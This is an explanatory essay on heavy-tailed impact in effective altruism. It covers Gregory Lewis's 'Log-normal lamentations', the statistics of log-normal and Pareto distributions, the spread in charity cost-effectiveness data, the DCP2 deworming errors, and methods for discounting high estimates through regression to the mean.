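# "Log-normal lamentations": heavy-tailed impact and the reliability of effective-altruist estimates

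## What Lewis argued in 2015, and why the shape of the distribution matters

Effective altruism is a research field and a practical movement whose members look for the best ways of doing good and try to act on what they find, mostly through their donations and choice of career. They think the search is worthwhile because the options differ so much. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

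If people differ in anything like the same way, most of those who take the idea seriously will do far less good than a few of their friends. In *Log-normal lamentations*, Gregory Lewis (2015), a doctor, asked how they should live with that. He published the essay on his own site on 18 May 2015 and on the Effective Altruism Forum a day later. It is a personal piece with no data, and he labelled it "Morose. Also very roughly drafted". Lewis was earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid job to donate much of the income. He had given about £15,000 by then and was proud of it, but he knew several people who had each given around ten times as much.

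### Three distributions

The title refers to the log-normal distribution, and the argument depends on it. The more familiar normal distribution, or bell curve, arises when many small independent influences add up. Its tails are thin, with about 16% of cases more than one standard deviation above the mean, 2.3% more than two, and 0.13% more than three.

A log-normal distribution arises when the influences multiply instead. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the natural logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This σ, the log standard deviation, determines how unequally the quantity is distributed.

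Half of the logarithms lie below μ, so the median of the quantity is e^μ. The mean is higher, e^(μ+σ²/2), because a few very large values pull it up. The logarithm of the mean is σ/2 standard deviations above μ, so the share of cases below the mean is Φ(σ/2), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x.

To find the share of the total that the top few hold, we weight every case by its size. The logarithms still form a bell curve of the same width, but its centre is σ standard deviations higher. If the top fraction p begins z standard deviations above the old centre (for the top 1%, z is 2.33), it begins z − σ standard deviations above the new one, so its share of the total is Φ(σ − z).

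| σ | Mean ÷ median | Cases below the mean | 99th percentile ÷ median | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 55% | 1.8 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 69% | 10 | 9% |
| 1.75 | 4.6 | 81% | 59 | 28% |

With σ at 1.75, the mean is 4.6 times the median, four in five people are below the mean, and the top 1% account for more than a quarter of the total. The top 1% account for only about 2% when σ is 0.25, and a plot of the data would look much like a bell curve. Mathematicians still class both distributions as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve.

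In a comment on *How much does performance differ between people*, a post about unequal achievement at work, the forum user AGB, who works in finance, objected to the reasoning that when several factors multiply, the result must be log-normal, hence heavy-tailed, and so the top 1% must matter a great deal. How much the top 1% matters depends on how heavy the tail is. AGB multiplied two bell curves shaped like the distribution of IQ, and the top 1% of the products held only 1.6% of the total. (It would take well over a hundred such factors to reach a σ of 1.75.) AGB added that in finance the log-normal has a reputation for tails that are far too thin, because real stock prices jump more than it predicts.

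The Pareto distribution, or power law, has an even fatter tail than the log-normal. The chance that a quantity exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and a lower α means a fatter tail. Each doubling of x divides this chance by the same factor, 2^α, whereas in a log-normal each doubling divides it by more than the one before. As long as α is above 1, the top fraction p holds p^(1−1/α) of the total. As with the log-normal, the top share therefore depends heavily on the parameter. The top 1% holds 53% of the total when α is 1.16, the value behind the "80:20 rule", but less than 5% when α is 3.

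### Why the outlook hurts

Lewis gave four reasons why thinking like an effective altruist is bad for the ego. The first was the company effective altruists keep. He remembered an intern house whose residents included the top philosophy students of Cambridge, Yale and Princeton. He argued that groups that admit only people above some threshold have a lopsided distribution, in which a few exceptional members pull up the average and most of the others are below it.

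That is true even if ability itself follows a bell curve. Among people more than two standard deviations above the mean, the average is 2.37 standard deviations, and 61% fall below it. Selection alone puts most of the group below its average, but not far below. The median is 2.28, and the top 1% starts at 3.5. On an IQ scale, the median would be 134, the average 136, and the top 1% would start at 153.

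In a footnote, Lewis imagined a ladder of ever more selective groups, from the best mathematician at school up to the Fields medallists, where the best person in each group is in the middle of the next. On a bell curve, the gaps shrink on the way up. People more than two standard deviations above the mean exceed that threshold by 0.37 standard deviations on average, while people more than three above it exceed theirs by 0.28. On a Pareto curve, the people above any threshold form a scaled-up copy of the whole population, so the ratios never shrink. Lewis correctly noted that the ladder would be worst in that case.

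His argument therefore depends mostly on his next reason, that the fields effective altruists go into are heavy-tailed. He listed income from new companies (which caps what a founder can give away), papers and citations in academia, the results of direct projects, and, more tentatively, a person's importance in a social network. He thought these were commonly log-normal and often perhaps Pareto. People who do well in finance could leave university on starting salaries above the highest he ever expected to earn, and he feared that his own gifts would be a rounding error next to theirs. If donations followed a log-normal distribution with σ at 1.75, one donor in eleven would give at least ten times as much as the median donor, and one in about 235 would give at least a hundred times as much. With σ at 0.25, there would be effectively no donors in either group. Data would be needed to establish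 how unequal these outcomes are, and Lewis offered only examples.

His third reason, given in brackets, was that effective altruists like to quantify and tend to assume that different kinds of good convert into one another. In medicine, Lewis could find doctors who knew more than he did or communicated better, but rarely one who was better at everything. A median doctor is worse than a random colleague on any one quality half the time, but worse on all of five unrelated qualities only one time in 32. This protection disappears when everything is converted into healthy years of life per pound, because people can then be ranked on a single scale. Lewis suspected that this gives people a motive to spread their efforts across several fields, where nobody beats them at everything, though he allowed for more innocent explanations, such as diminishing returns and a shortage of people.

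The last reason is luck. An action's ex ante value is its expected value beforehand, and its ex post value is what it turned out to be worth. For would-be entrepreneurs, academics, politicians and leading journalists, the two can differ greatly. Suppose such a career has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise does none, while a safe job reliably does 20. The risky career has an ex ante value of 50 units, so it is the better choice. Yet of a hundred people who take it, about 95 will achieve nothing. Lewis doubted that having chosen well would console them much, since people are mostly rewarded for results.

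One commenter on the Forum had a different experience. The effective altruists they knew supported risky projects that were good ideas beforehand, and sincerely praised the decision after a project failed, which took away some of the sting. The commenter also saw a difficulty, because it helps to ask after a failure whether anyone could have foreseen it, and if so, the bet may not have been a good one.

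### Gifts add up, research can collide

Lewis thought that donors lose less than researchers can when someone else achieves more. If he pays to deworm one child and a richer friend pays for a thousand, the child he paid for benefits just as much as if the friend had given nothing. But suppose he works for years on a malaria vaccine, and a brilliant scientist who has used none of his work finds one first. His effort is then worth almost nothing, even though joining the search may have been an excellent decision.

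If ten teams work independently on a vaccine, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%. With nine teams it would be 61.3%, so the tenth team adds 3.9 percentage points. If the vaccine would save a million lives, the tenth team saves about 39,000 lives in expectation, which is a strong reason to fund it. Afterwards, though, there is a 96% chance that the tenth team will have made no difference, either because it failed or because another team also succeeded. Even if it does find a vaccine, there is a 61% chance that another team has one too.

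Real teams are less separate than this. When one team publishes a dead end, others can avoid it, and one Forum commenter, who worried more about displaced work than about wounded pride, suggested publishing quickly and in small steps for that reason. Being first also has some value, though perhaps not much. In the comments on Sarah Weiler's *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024), one reader noted that when a large prize attracts many teams, the winner may only have brought the vaccine forward by a few months, and much of the credit may belong to whoever funded the prize.

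The same thread contains a reason to doubt that donors are as safe as Lewis thought. GiveWell, which researches charities and steers money to the best ones it finds, may cover the shortfall when one of its favourites raises too little. A gift of £1,000 to that charity then frees £1,000 of other people's money, and the gift's real effect is whatever that money buys. If its next use is half as good, the gift does half as much good as the donor believed. If a large donor keeps the money, the gift has achieved nothing for the charity. Still, a displaced gift will usually have some effect somewhere, while a scientist who loses the race may have none.

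### What Lewis advised

Lewis had no solution and guessed that there was none. Every outlook has drawbacks, he wrote, and this might be one of effective altruism's; he thought it better to admit this than to defend the movement as harmless. He wanted people to discuss results frankly but gently. Someone whose work is useless, or worse, would want to know, but should be told with care. He distrusted "Crocker's rules", a convention by which people announce that others need not be polite to them, because he thought people take in criticism better when it is polite, probably including those who say they don't mind rudeness.

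Beyond that, his best suggestion was to "suck it up". The comparisons hurt people more when they care more about their standing in the community and about doing more good than their friends. Lewis would rather see rivals compete over donations than luxury goods, but he would have preferred them to care less about winning and to think about how to do the most good.

A commenter suggested that if a few people achieve most of what gets done, others might do a lot of good by helping them, as an assistant, a reliable early employee, or the person who makes a useful introduction. With σ at 1.75, a person at the 99th percentile achieves 59 times the median, so an assistant who makes that person 2% more effective adds more than a median person does alone. This assumes that the assistant can identify such a person in time, and that nobody equally good would have taken the job. The commenter granted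 that helpers might never be able to measure their contribution, but thought that sharing in someone else's success could make the comparison with high achievers less discouraging.

### Weiler's objection

All of this assumes that each person has a distinct amount of impact, which can be compared with somebody else's. Weiler doubted this, arguing that any result depends on the people who acted earlier, the people who act later, and the people who shaped whoever is acting now. The polio vaccine did little good until governments and companies delivered it and the public agreed to take it. A US president can achieve hardly anything alone. She suspected that if the credit were divided among everyone involved, nobody's impact would be orders of magnitude above the rest. She first called the essay "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals".

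She also worried that the belief could lead people to look down on teaching, nursing or voting, and could breed arrogance in those who think they belong at the top and helplessness in those who don't. These are reasons to be careful with the idea but, as Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments, they are not evidence that it is false.

Her point about credit is partly right, as one of her own examples shows. Alec saves 1,000 lives with the help of twenty others. If the project would have collapsed without any one of the 21, each can truthfully say that 1,000 people would have died otherwise, and their claims add up to 21,000 lives. With the ten vaccine teams, the sum is too low. Each team adds 3.9 percentage points to what the other nine would have managed, for a total of 39, but together the ten raised the chance by 65. Several commenters mentioned the Shapley value, a rule from game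 theory that credits each participant with the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. It gives Alec and each helper about 48 lives and each vaccine team 6.5 points, so the shares add up to the actual total in both cases.

Someone choosing between two actions needs to know how the world would differ depending on the choice. Dawn Drescher, another commenter, argued that one can usually work this out without dividing up the credit. Jeff Kaufman gave the example of two people whose jobs do the world neither good nor harm. One gives $100,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities and the other gives $1,000. He asked whether the first person's expected impact wasn't 100 times the second's. Weiler agreed that it was, other things being equal, and that this seemed to contradict her conclusion.

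On 27 March 2024, thirteen days after publishing, she added an appendix tentatively accepting that counterfactual impact (the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened otherwise) does follow a power law in some decisions. She still held that supporters' contributions flatten the distribution considerably, that uncertainty flattens expected impact further, and that counting impact person by person makes it easy to dismiss people whose work everyone depends on.

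Kaufman's example is hard to answer, but it is also the easiest case for his side, because money adds up and one donor can give a hundred times more than another. It doesn't show how much researchers or campaigners differ. Cotton-Barratt's reply applies more broadly. He expected that a power law would still more or less hold once credit was shared out properly. He thought a better reason for doubt was that the case for a power law is stronger ex post, when one looks back at results, than ex ante, when people have to choose.

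He also asked for ratios instead of labels, and offered some. He guessed that among people who try at least a little to do good through their work, impact judged afterwards would span two to four orders of magnitude across the 50th, 90th, 99th and 99.99th percentiles. On a log-normal curve, that means a σ between about 1.2 and 2.5, with the top 1% holding 14% to 56% of the total. The spread in impact that anyone could have foreseen must be narrower. In the career gamble described earlier, the results run from 0 to 1,000 units of good, but all hundred people who took it had the same expected value of 50 when they chose.

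## How unequal impact is, among interventions and among people

Lewis took for granted that impact is very unequal. The best-known evidence comes from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 World Bank report with cost-effectiveness estimates for just over 100 health interventions. DCP2 measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. If deafness counts as losing a third of full health, someone who is deaf for ten years and then dies five years early loses 5 + 10 × 0.333 = 8.33 DALYs.

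Toby Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, ranked the interventions by cost-effectiveness. The worst, surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma (an AIDS-related cancer), averted 0.02 DALYs per $1,000. The median intervention averted 5, and the best about 300. The best therefore did about 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst, and about 60 times as much as the median. If a funder gave every intervention the same amount, the most effective fifth would produce 80% of the benefits.

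Benjamin Todd (2023) puts the mean at 23 DALYs per $1,000 in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. In a log-normal distribution, a mean 4.6 times the median implies a σ of about 1.75, and the top fifth would then hold 82% of the total, close to Ord's 80%.

The curve fits less well at the ends. With that σ, the best 2.5% of interventions should average about 17 times the mean, but in the DCP2 they average 250 DALYs per $1,000, or 11 times the mean. The low end extends further than the curve predicts. The worst intervention is 1/250 as cost-effective as the median, while the best is only 60 times as cost-effective. The standard deviation of the logarithms counts both ends equally, so it gives a larger σ of about 2.2.

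Todd collected every similar dataset he could find to see whether Ord's pattern was limited to global health. The table gives the average of the top 2.5% as a multiple of the median and of the mean.

| Interventions | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (DCP2) | 52 | 11 |
| Health in poor countries (third edition, DCP3) | 38 | 10 |
| Health in poor countries (World Health Organization, incremental costs) | 93 | 16 |
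| Public health in the UK | 120 | 15 |
| US social programmes with positive returns | 68 | 16 |
| Education in poorer countries | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 | 8 |

The top 2.5% of interventions were roughly 20 to 200 times better than the median and 8 to 20 times better than the mean. These ratios are noisy because the top 2.5% contains so few interventions. It is three in the DCP2, and it can hardly be more than one in the education data, which has 41 interventions, or the climate data, which has about 20.

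The spread is smaller in narrower fields. Among US criminal justice programmes with positive returns, the top 2.5% were about 3 times the mean, and in a British collection of teaching methods they were 2.2 times the mean. Differences between fields can be larger. Even the top 2.5% of British public health measures added fewer healthy years per pound than the average DCP2 intervention did per dollar.

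### The AidGrade data

AidGrade's large database of results from trials of development programmes seems to contradict the claim that impact is heavy-tailed. In 2015 the economist Eva Vivalt showed that the effects in the database roughly follow a bell curve. Robin Hanson, another economist, wondered whether effective altruists had been exaggerating, as youth movements tend to.

But Vivalt's data were effect sizes, as Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Effectiveness: Gaussian?* (2015). An effect size is the change in an outcome divided by the outcome's standard deviation. Better stoves that reduce chest pain by 0.51 standard deviations have an effect size of 0.51, whatever they cost and however much chest pain matters. If two programmes have the same effect size but one costs $1 per person and the other $100, the first is a hundred times as cost-effective. Todd added that curing a fifth of colds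 would have about the same effect size as curing a fifth of cancers.

Dividing by cost widened the spread in the DCP2 and the other datasets that Todd checked, whereas it would have narrowed the spread if expensive programmes reliably did more good. Kaufman also suspected that researchers avoid programmes with small effects, because detecting small effects requires large, expensive trials. AidGrade's bell curve is therefore compatible with a heavy-tailed distribution of cost-effectiveness, but it isn't evidence for one.

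### Log-normal or Pareto?

In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, Michael Dickens (2025) fitted a Pareto distribution to the cost-effectiveness estimates for the 93 interventions in DCP3 and got an α of 1.11. A goodness-of-fit test gave p = 0.79, meaning 79% of random samples from that distribution would fit it worse than the real data do. A log-normal distribution fit at least as well (p = 0.96), but a normal distribution fit very poorly (p < 0.000001). Dickens noted that these p-values are somewhat too high because he estimated the distributions' parameters from the same data.

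A commenter objected that the title claims more than this, and the choice of curve makes a large difference. The top 1% account for 63% of the total on a Pareto curve with α at 1.11, but about 27% on a log-normal curve with DCP3's mean and median. The two curves differ mainly in the far tail, and only about one of the 93 interventions is in the top 1%, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

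Errors in the estimates also make the tail look fatter than it is. Each published figure is the true value multiplied by some error. If the error is independent of the true value, the variances of their logarithms add. Suppose the DCP2's σ of 1.75 includes errors with a σ of 1. The true σ is then √(1.75² − 1²) = 1.44, and the top 1% of interventions account for 19% of the total instead of 28%.

Dickens simulated the same effect for the Pareto distribution. He drew true values, multiplied them by random errors and fitted a new curve to the results. When the errors had a σ of 0.5, which he called a 50% error, a true α of 1.15 looked like 1.11. With a σ of 1, or a 100% error, about a third of estimates would be wrong by a factor of more than 2.7, and a true α of 1.8 looked like 1.11. On a Pareto curve with an α of 1.8, the top 1% hold only 13% of the total.

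The good fit doesn't show that the errors are small. With 10,000 simulated interventions, errors of 100% spoiled the Pareto fit, but with 93 interventions the fit usually still looked fine.

### An error of a hundredfold

The DCP2 put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, which made deworming the second most cost-effective intervention in the report. GiveWell thought the figure looked odd and corresponded with six researchers for months before obtaining the spreadsheet behind it. GiveWell found five errors, which it described in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011). Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43 per DALY, almost 100 times the original figure.

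Nearly all the benefit had come from one symptom, a mental impairment caused by roundworm. The researchers counted every child at risk as having the impairment, though only about 5% do, and applied a number meant for a million children to about 200,000. Together these mistakes inflated the number of cases about a hundredfold. The official list of severity weights also had two entries swapped, so an impairment about as serious as anaemia was weighted almost as heavily as blindness.

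The researchers who made the estimate confirmed the main errors. GiveWell considered the corrected figure too harsh, partly because it left out long-term effects. GiveWell's own best guess was $30 to $80 per DALY, still 9 to 23 times the published cost. A year earlier, GiveWell had learned that the DCP2's figure for another kind of deworming contained a typo, giving $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY instead of $336 to $692.

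If errors had a σ of 1, as in Dickens's more pessimistic simulation, an error of almost a hundredfold in a given direction would occur about once in 400,000 estimates. The deworming figures were the only DCP2 figures GiveWell had been able to examine in depth, and it had chosen them partly because they looked suspicious. They are therefore not a fair sample, but large errors are probably still much more common than the simulation assumes.

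### What is left for a donor

Ord wrote that even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as effective as the worst. But few donors would otherwise have picked the worst. If the best intervention is a tenth as good as it looks and the median estimate is right, the gap between the best and the median falls from 60-fold to 6-fold.

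Todd thought that the best interventions should usually be compared with the mean. The ratio of best to worst is infinite if the worst programme achieves nothing, as some do. The median is a good comparison for someone who has already chosen a middling programme. If we know nothing about someone's choice, it is more like a random pick, whose expected value is the mean because it includes the chance of picking one of the best. Using the mean instead of the median reduces the advantage of the DCP2's top 2.5% from 52-fold to 11-fold. A donor who can rule out the worse half by common sense already does about twice as well as the mean, which halves the advantage again.

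Todd then asked how much of the measured advantage a donor could still get. Lucky errors usually inflate the estimates for the interventions that look best, and the researchers he spoke to would cut the top estimates by at least half, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Some of the best options are also no longer available. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective interventions in the data, but the Gates Foundation and other aid agencies already fund almost all of it.

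There are also reasons to think the differences are larger. Malaria kills people in Burkina Faso at about five times the rate in Kenya and 50 times the rate in India, so the same mosquito net does much more good in some places than in others. Trials also rarely cover lobbying or basic research, which Todd thought had produced many of philanthropy's greatest successes.

Todd had one good case to check this against. In the DCP2, insecticide-treated nets averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022, after more than a decade of scrutiny, GiveWell estimated that a charity distributing them could save a life for a little under $5,000 in some countries. If a life is worth 30 DALYs, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, one-fifteenth of the DCP2 figure. Todd attributed most of the fall to errors in the original estimate and some to the best opportunities having been used up. The new figure is barely above the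 DCP2's median of 5, but nobody has examined the median intervention as closely, and its estimate might also fall if they did.

In the end, Todd guessed that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times better than the mean, more likely towards the lower end. He thought that including interventions nobody can measure in advance might widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. Global health experts surveyed in 2020 gave higher estimates, with a median answer that the best charity is 100 times better than the average one. Todd suggested that they may have been comparing the single best charity with the median, or looking back at results, but he thought it would be reasonable to trust them over him.

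### Indirect effects

These figures count only the main benefit of each programme. In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*, Brian Tomasik (2014) argued that differences between charities shrink once one counts everything else a charity does, such as training staff, contributing to research or drawing people into charitable work. In his example, charity A does 1,000 units of good by its main measure and charity B does 1. On three other measures, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times as good as B rather than 1,000 times.

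People also move between causes. If 5% of those who join a less important cause later move to a more important one, and few move the other way, recruiting for the more important cause is at most about 20 times as valuable as recruiting for the other. Finally, outstanding charities tend to attract other donors, which reduces the value of an extra gift.

Tomasik suspected that many of the charities most people would consider worthwhile differ by at most 10 to 100 times in expected value, and by less than about 5 times within a field. He called his own arguments weak.

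His example depends on adding the indirect effects to the direct ones. A reply, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), multiplies them instead. If total impact is the direct effect D times a factor F, and D and F are independent, then E[DF] = E[D] × E[F]. A charity with 1,000 times the expected direct effect of another then also has 1,000 times the expected total impact, as long as F has the same expected value for both.

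The right model depends on the effect. Healthier people earn more, so extra income should grow roughly in proportion to the health gained, and the ratio between two health charities hardly changes. Staff training depends more on a charity's budget than on how many DALYs it averts. If every $1,000 spent on health brought side benefits worth 5 DALYs, the gap between the DCP2's best intervention and its median would fall from 60-fold to about 30-fold. Tomasik's argument therefore works well against claims of 1,000-fold differences, but side benefits would have to be very large to reduce an 11-fold advantage over the mean to 5-fold.

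### The tail of harm

Some of Tomasik's numbers are negative, and some programmes do harm. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea (2020) argued that the usual reasons for expecting a heavy tail of good also support a heavy tail of harm, in which the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more damage than moderately harmful ones. If a programme's impact is the product of its reach, duration and strength, the same factors multiply the damage when it backfires.

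About 70 of the roughly 370 US social programmes in Todd's collection, or 19%, left people worse off. These harmful programmes lost $8 per dollar spent on average, and the worst 2.5% of them lost $140, or 18 times the average. The successful programmes were about as unequal, with the top 2.5% at 16 times their average. But the harmful ones were fewer and smaller in scale. If every programme received the same funding, the successful ones would add about $18 per dollar spent across the whole set, and the harmful ones would subtract about $1.50.

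Harmful interventions were rare in the health data. This may be partly because researchers tend to test programmes they expect to work, and because DALYs leave out side effects such as a government cutting its own health spending. The evidence therefore supports Kokotajlo and Oprea on the shape of the harmful tail, but not on its size relative to the beneficial one, at least among programmes that have been evaluated.

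### People

In *How much does performance differ between people* (2021), Max Daniel and Todd reviewed the research on individual achievement and found that the size of the differences varies enormously with the field and the measure. Some of the shares below come from curves fitted to the data.

| Measure | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity in start-ups funded by Y Combinator | over 80% |
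| Donations by respondents to a 2019 survey of effective altruists | 57% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Citations of scientists with long careers | 7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4% |
| Output of cooks and people in similar jobs | 3.7% |
| Output of mail carriers and people in similar jobs | 3% |

The donation figures are the most direct test of Lewis's essay, and they support it. A donor at the 80th percentile gave 7 times the median, one at the 90th gave 17 times, and one at the 99th gave 160 times. Between a tenth and a fifth of donors therefore gave at least ten times the median. These ratios correspond to a log-normal with a σ of about 2.2, higher than the 1.75 implied by the DCP2's mean and median, and the top 1% gave even more than that distribution predicts.

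Scientists differ much less by these measures, and citations may exaggerate the differences in how much they contribute. One commenter on the review pointed out that researchers all tend to cite the same paper, even when the next best is nearly as good.

Daniel and Todd also asked how well anyone can pick out top performers in advance. Their best evidence came from a 2016 study in which Roberta Sinatra and colleagues examined 2,887 physicists with long careers. In their model, a paper's citations equal the scientist's ability, which stays constant, multiplied by luck, which varies from paper to paper. Luck matters most for any single paper, but it averages out over a career, so differences in ability explain most of the differences in total citations. Estimates of ability from early papers also predicted Nobel prizes better than simple citation counts did.

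For about 40% of scientists who wrote more than 70 papers, a forecast based on their first 20 papers was off by more than two standard deviations. The method is also slow, because it uses the citations a paper has collected after ten years. Judging someone on their first six years of work therefore takes sixteen years.

In mathematics, each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a 42-point contest for school pupils, was associated with 4.5% more citations later. At that rate, ten extra points would mean about 55% more. A Canadian programme that rates inventions for a fee also predicted success well. Of the inventions it gave its highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with its lowest rating did.

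A good predictor doesn't by itself make the forecasts heavy-tailed. In Daniel and Todd's lottery example, the number of tickets people buy predicts their winnings, and the winnings are extremely unequal, but expected winnings are only as unequal as the number of tickets. Similarly, if achievement is intelligence times luck, and only luck is heavy-tailed, forecasts based on intelligence will follow a bell curve.

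Suppose achievement is log-normal with σ = 1.75, and measurable traits account for half the variance of its logarithm. Forecasts based on those traits then have a σ of 1.75/√2, or about 1.24. The 1% of people with the highest forecasts would be expected to produce 14% of the total, compared with 28% for the 1% who actually achieve the most.

The review left Daniel and Todd a little less confident that extreme differences in expected performance are widespread, but they still guessed that large ones are common in complex work whose results can grow without limit. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an 80,000 Hours summary for readers planning their careers, Todd wrote that in a field like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher. The gain appears smaller in the review's own figures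 for career citations. Scientists at the 80th percentile had 2.1 times the median and those at the 90th had 3.1 times, a difference of about 50%, and these figures measure past results, which include luck.

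## How far to discount a high estimate

GiveWell's 2022 figure for mosquito nets was about a fifteenth of the DCP2's. We should expect most estimates that stand out to fall at least somewhat. A charity can have a high estimate because it is good, because the errors favoured it, or both. Donors who choose charities for their high estimates therefore also choose some favourable errors, which better measurement later removes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is harder to say how large the fall should be.

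### Why the tails come apart

Lewis (2014) began *Why the tails come apart* with examples from sport. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6'7", yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in the NBA. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best players of their time. Hidden drawbacks might explain some of this (very tall people may be less agile), but Lewis thought the pattern was too common for them to be the whole explanation.

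He imagined that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, two unrelated traits that matter equally and follow bell curves. If ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, around 500 are three above it. About one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, so the 500 should include about eleven such people and the ten probably none. Those eleven score at least 3 + 2 = 5, while a typical member of the cleverest group scores 4 + 0 = 4. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though the cleverest ten are richer on average.

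The same reasoning applies to charities if we replace intelligence with a charity's true value, conscientiousness with the luck in its estimate, and wealth with the estimate itself. The charity with the highest estimate is probably not the best one. Lewis thought this had limited practical relevance, because donors don't know which other charity is better, and the one with the highest estimate is still their best choice. It might be a reason to spread money across several charities sooner, but he thought it should mainly make people less confident.

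Readers of *Why the tails come apart* on the forum LessWrong looked at how often the same item comes top on two correlated measures. In one reader's simulations, this happened more than half the time only when the correlation was above about 0.95. Another reader found that mathematicians had shown by 1960 that, unless the correlation is perfect, the chance falls towards zero as the list gets longer.

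### Lewis's method

Three months later, in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, Lewis (2014) tried to calculate the discount. He had seen people mention regression to the mean as a caveat, or discount estimates slightly, for example by treating GiveWell's $45 per DALY for malaria nets as perhaps $60. He proposed multiplying the estimate by r², the share of the variation in true values that the estimates capture. He did this with logarithms because he took cost-effectiveness to be roughly log-normal.

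At $45 per DALY, $100,000 averts 2,222 DALYs. The base-10 logarithm of 2,222 is 3.347. Lewis thought highly of GiveWell and guessed that its estimates had an r² of 0.9, so he multiplied the logarithm by 0.9 and got 3.012. That corresponds to 1,028 DALYs per $100,000, or $97 per DALY. With an r² of 0.8, the cost rises to $210 per DALY.

Even a very good estimate thus shrank by more than half, and weaker ones shrank far more. For an estimate that The Humane League, an animal charity, spares 3,400 animals from life on a farm per $1,000, Lewis guessed an r² of 0.4, which reduced the figure to about 25 animals. He guessed 0.1 for a charity trying to build safe AI, which would then need an estimate above 10^25 DALYs per dollar to beat the nets.

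Lewis concluded that back-of-the-envelope comparisons were probably worthless, and that research to improve the estimates was more valuable than he had thought. He knew that people could choose an r² to suit the causes they already liked. He also wondered whether the post was "an over-long elaboration on a very simple error", and asked readers to tell him if so.

### What counts as average

Multiplying a logarithm by 0.9 moves it towards zero, the logarithm of 1. A commenter pointed out that Lewis had therefore unknowingly assumed that the average intervention averts 1 DALY per $100,000. If the average is instead 1 DALY per $10,000, its logarithm on his scale is 1. The discounted logarithm is then 1 + 0.9 × (3.347 − 1) = 3.112, and the nets cost $77 per DALY.

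Neither average is realistic. The DCP2's median of 5 DALYs per $1,000 would give about $52. (This figure and the next are illustrations, not Lewis's or the commenter's.) Lewis had argued that the average hardly matters if it is far below the estimate. That is true if we subtract the average from the estimate, but not if we subtract their logarithms.

The problem is worse for weak estimates. Lewis counted animals per $1,000 but DALYs per $100,000. If he had also counted animals per $100,000, his method would have cut an estimate of 3,400 animals per $1,000 to the equivalent of 1.6 per $1,000, instead of about 25.

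### r or r²?

Some readers objected that the multiplier should be r, not r². Vasco Grilo made the same correction in a comment in 2023. Who is right depends on how the estimates go wrong. If the logarithms of the estimates and of the true values both follow bell curves with the same average, the expected logarithm of the true value is

average + r × (s_T ÷ s_E) × (estimate − average),

where s_T is the standard deviation of the true values and s_E that of the estimates, all in logarithms.

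Lewis assumed that estimates and true values are about equally spread. Under that assumption, s_T ÷ s_E is 1 and the multiplier is r. With an r² of 0.9, r is 0.95. If we keep his implicit average, the nets would then cost about $67 per DALY instead of $97.

But if each estimate is the true value plus independent noise, the estimates are more spread out than the true values, and r equals s_T ÷ s_E. The multiplier is then r × r, which matches Lewis's.

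Eric Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, imagined trials of health programmes whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the trials add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the results have a variance of 2, half of it from true quality, so a programme with a result of 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the variance is 10, only a tenth of it from true quality, and the same result implies an expected quality of 0.4. With a thousand trials of each kind, nearly all the highest results come from the noisy trials, but after the discount the ten best-looking programmes almost certainly all come from the precise ones.

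A reader of *How much do you believe your results* used this example to find a slip in Lewis's first post. Lewis had written that with an r² of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above the mean on one measure should be about two above it on the other. The answer is 2.8, because both measures have the same spread when expressed in standard deviations, which makes the multiplier r, or 0.71. About one person in 430 is at least that far above the mean, compared with one in 44 at two standard deviations.

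Independent noise probably better describes the errors in a rough cost-effectiveness estimate. Estimates are more widely spread than the true values unless their errors tend to pull extreme cases towards the middle, for example because the evaluator has already marked down surprising results. If the evaluator has marked them down by exactly the right amount, the estimates need no further discount.

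Lewis suggested measuring r² by comparing independent estimates of the same interventions, such as those in the DCP2 and its successor. If each estimate is the true value plus independent noise of the same size, the correlation between the two sets is r². He doubted that the two reports were independent, though. If both repeat the same mistake, their estimates will agree more closely without being any more accurate.

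### The median and the expected value

Another commenter noticed that turning a discounted logarithm back into a number gives the median of the possible true values. A donor who wants to do the most good on average needs their mean, which is higher in a log-normal distribution. Let y be the natural logarithm of the estimate, and suppose that the true values are log-normal with parameters μ and σ and that the estimates add independent noise. The expected value is then

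e^(μ + r²(y − μ) + σ²(1 − r²)/2).

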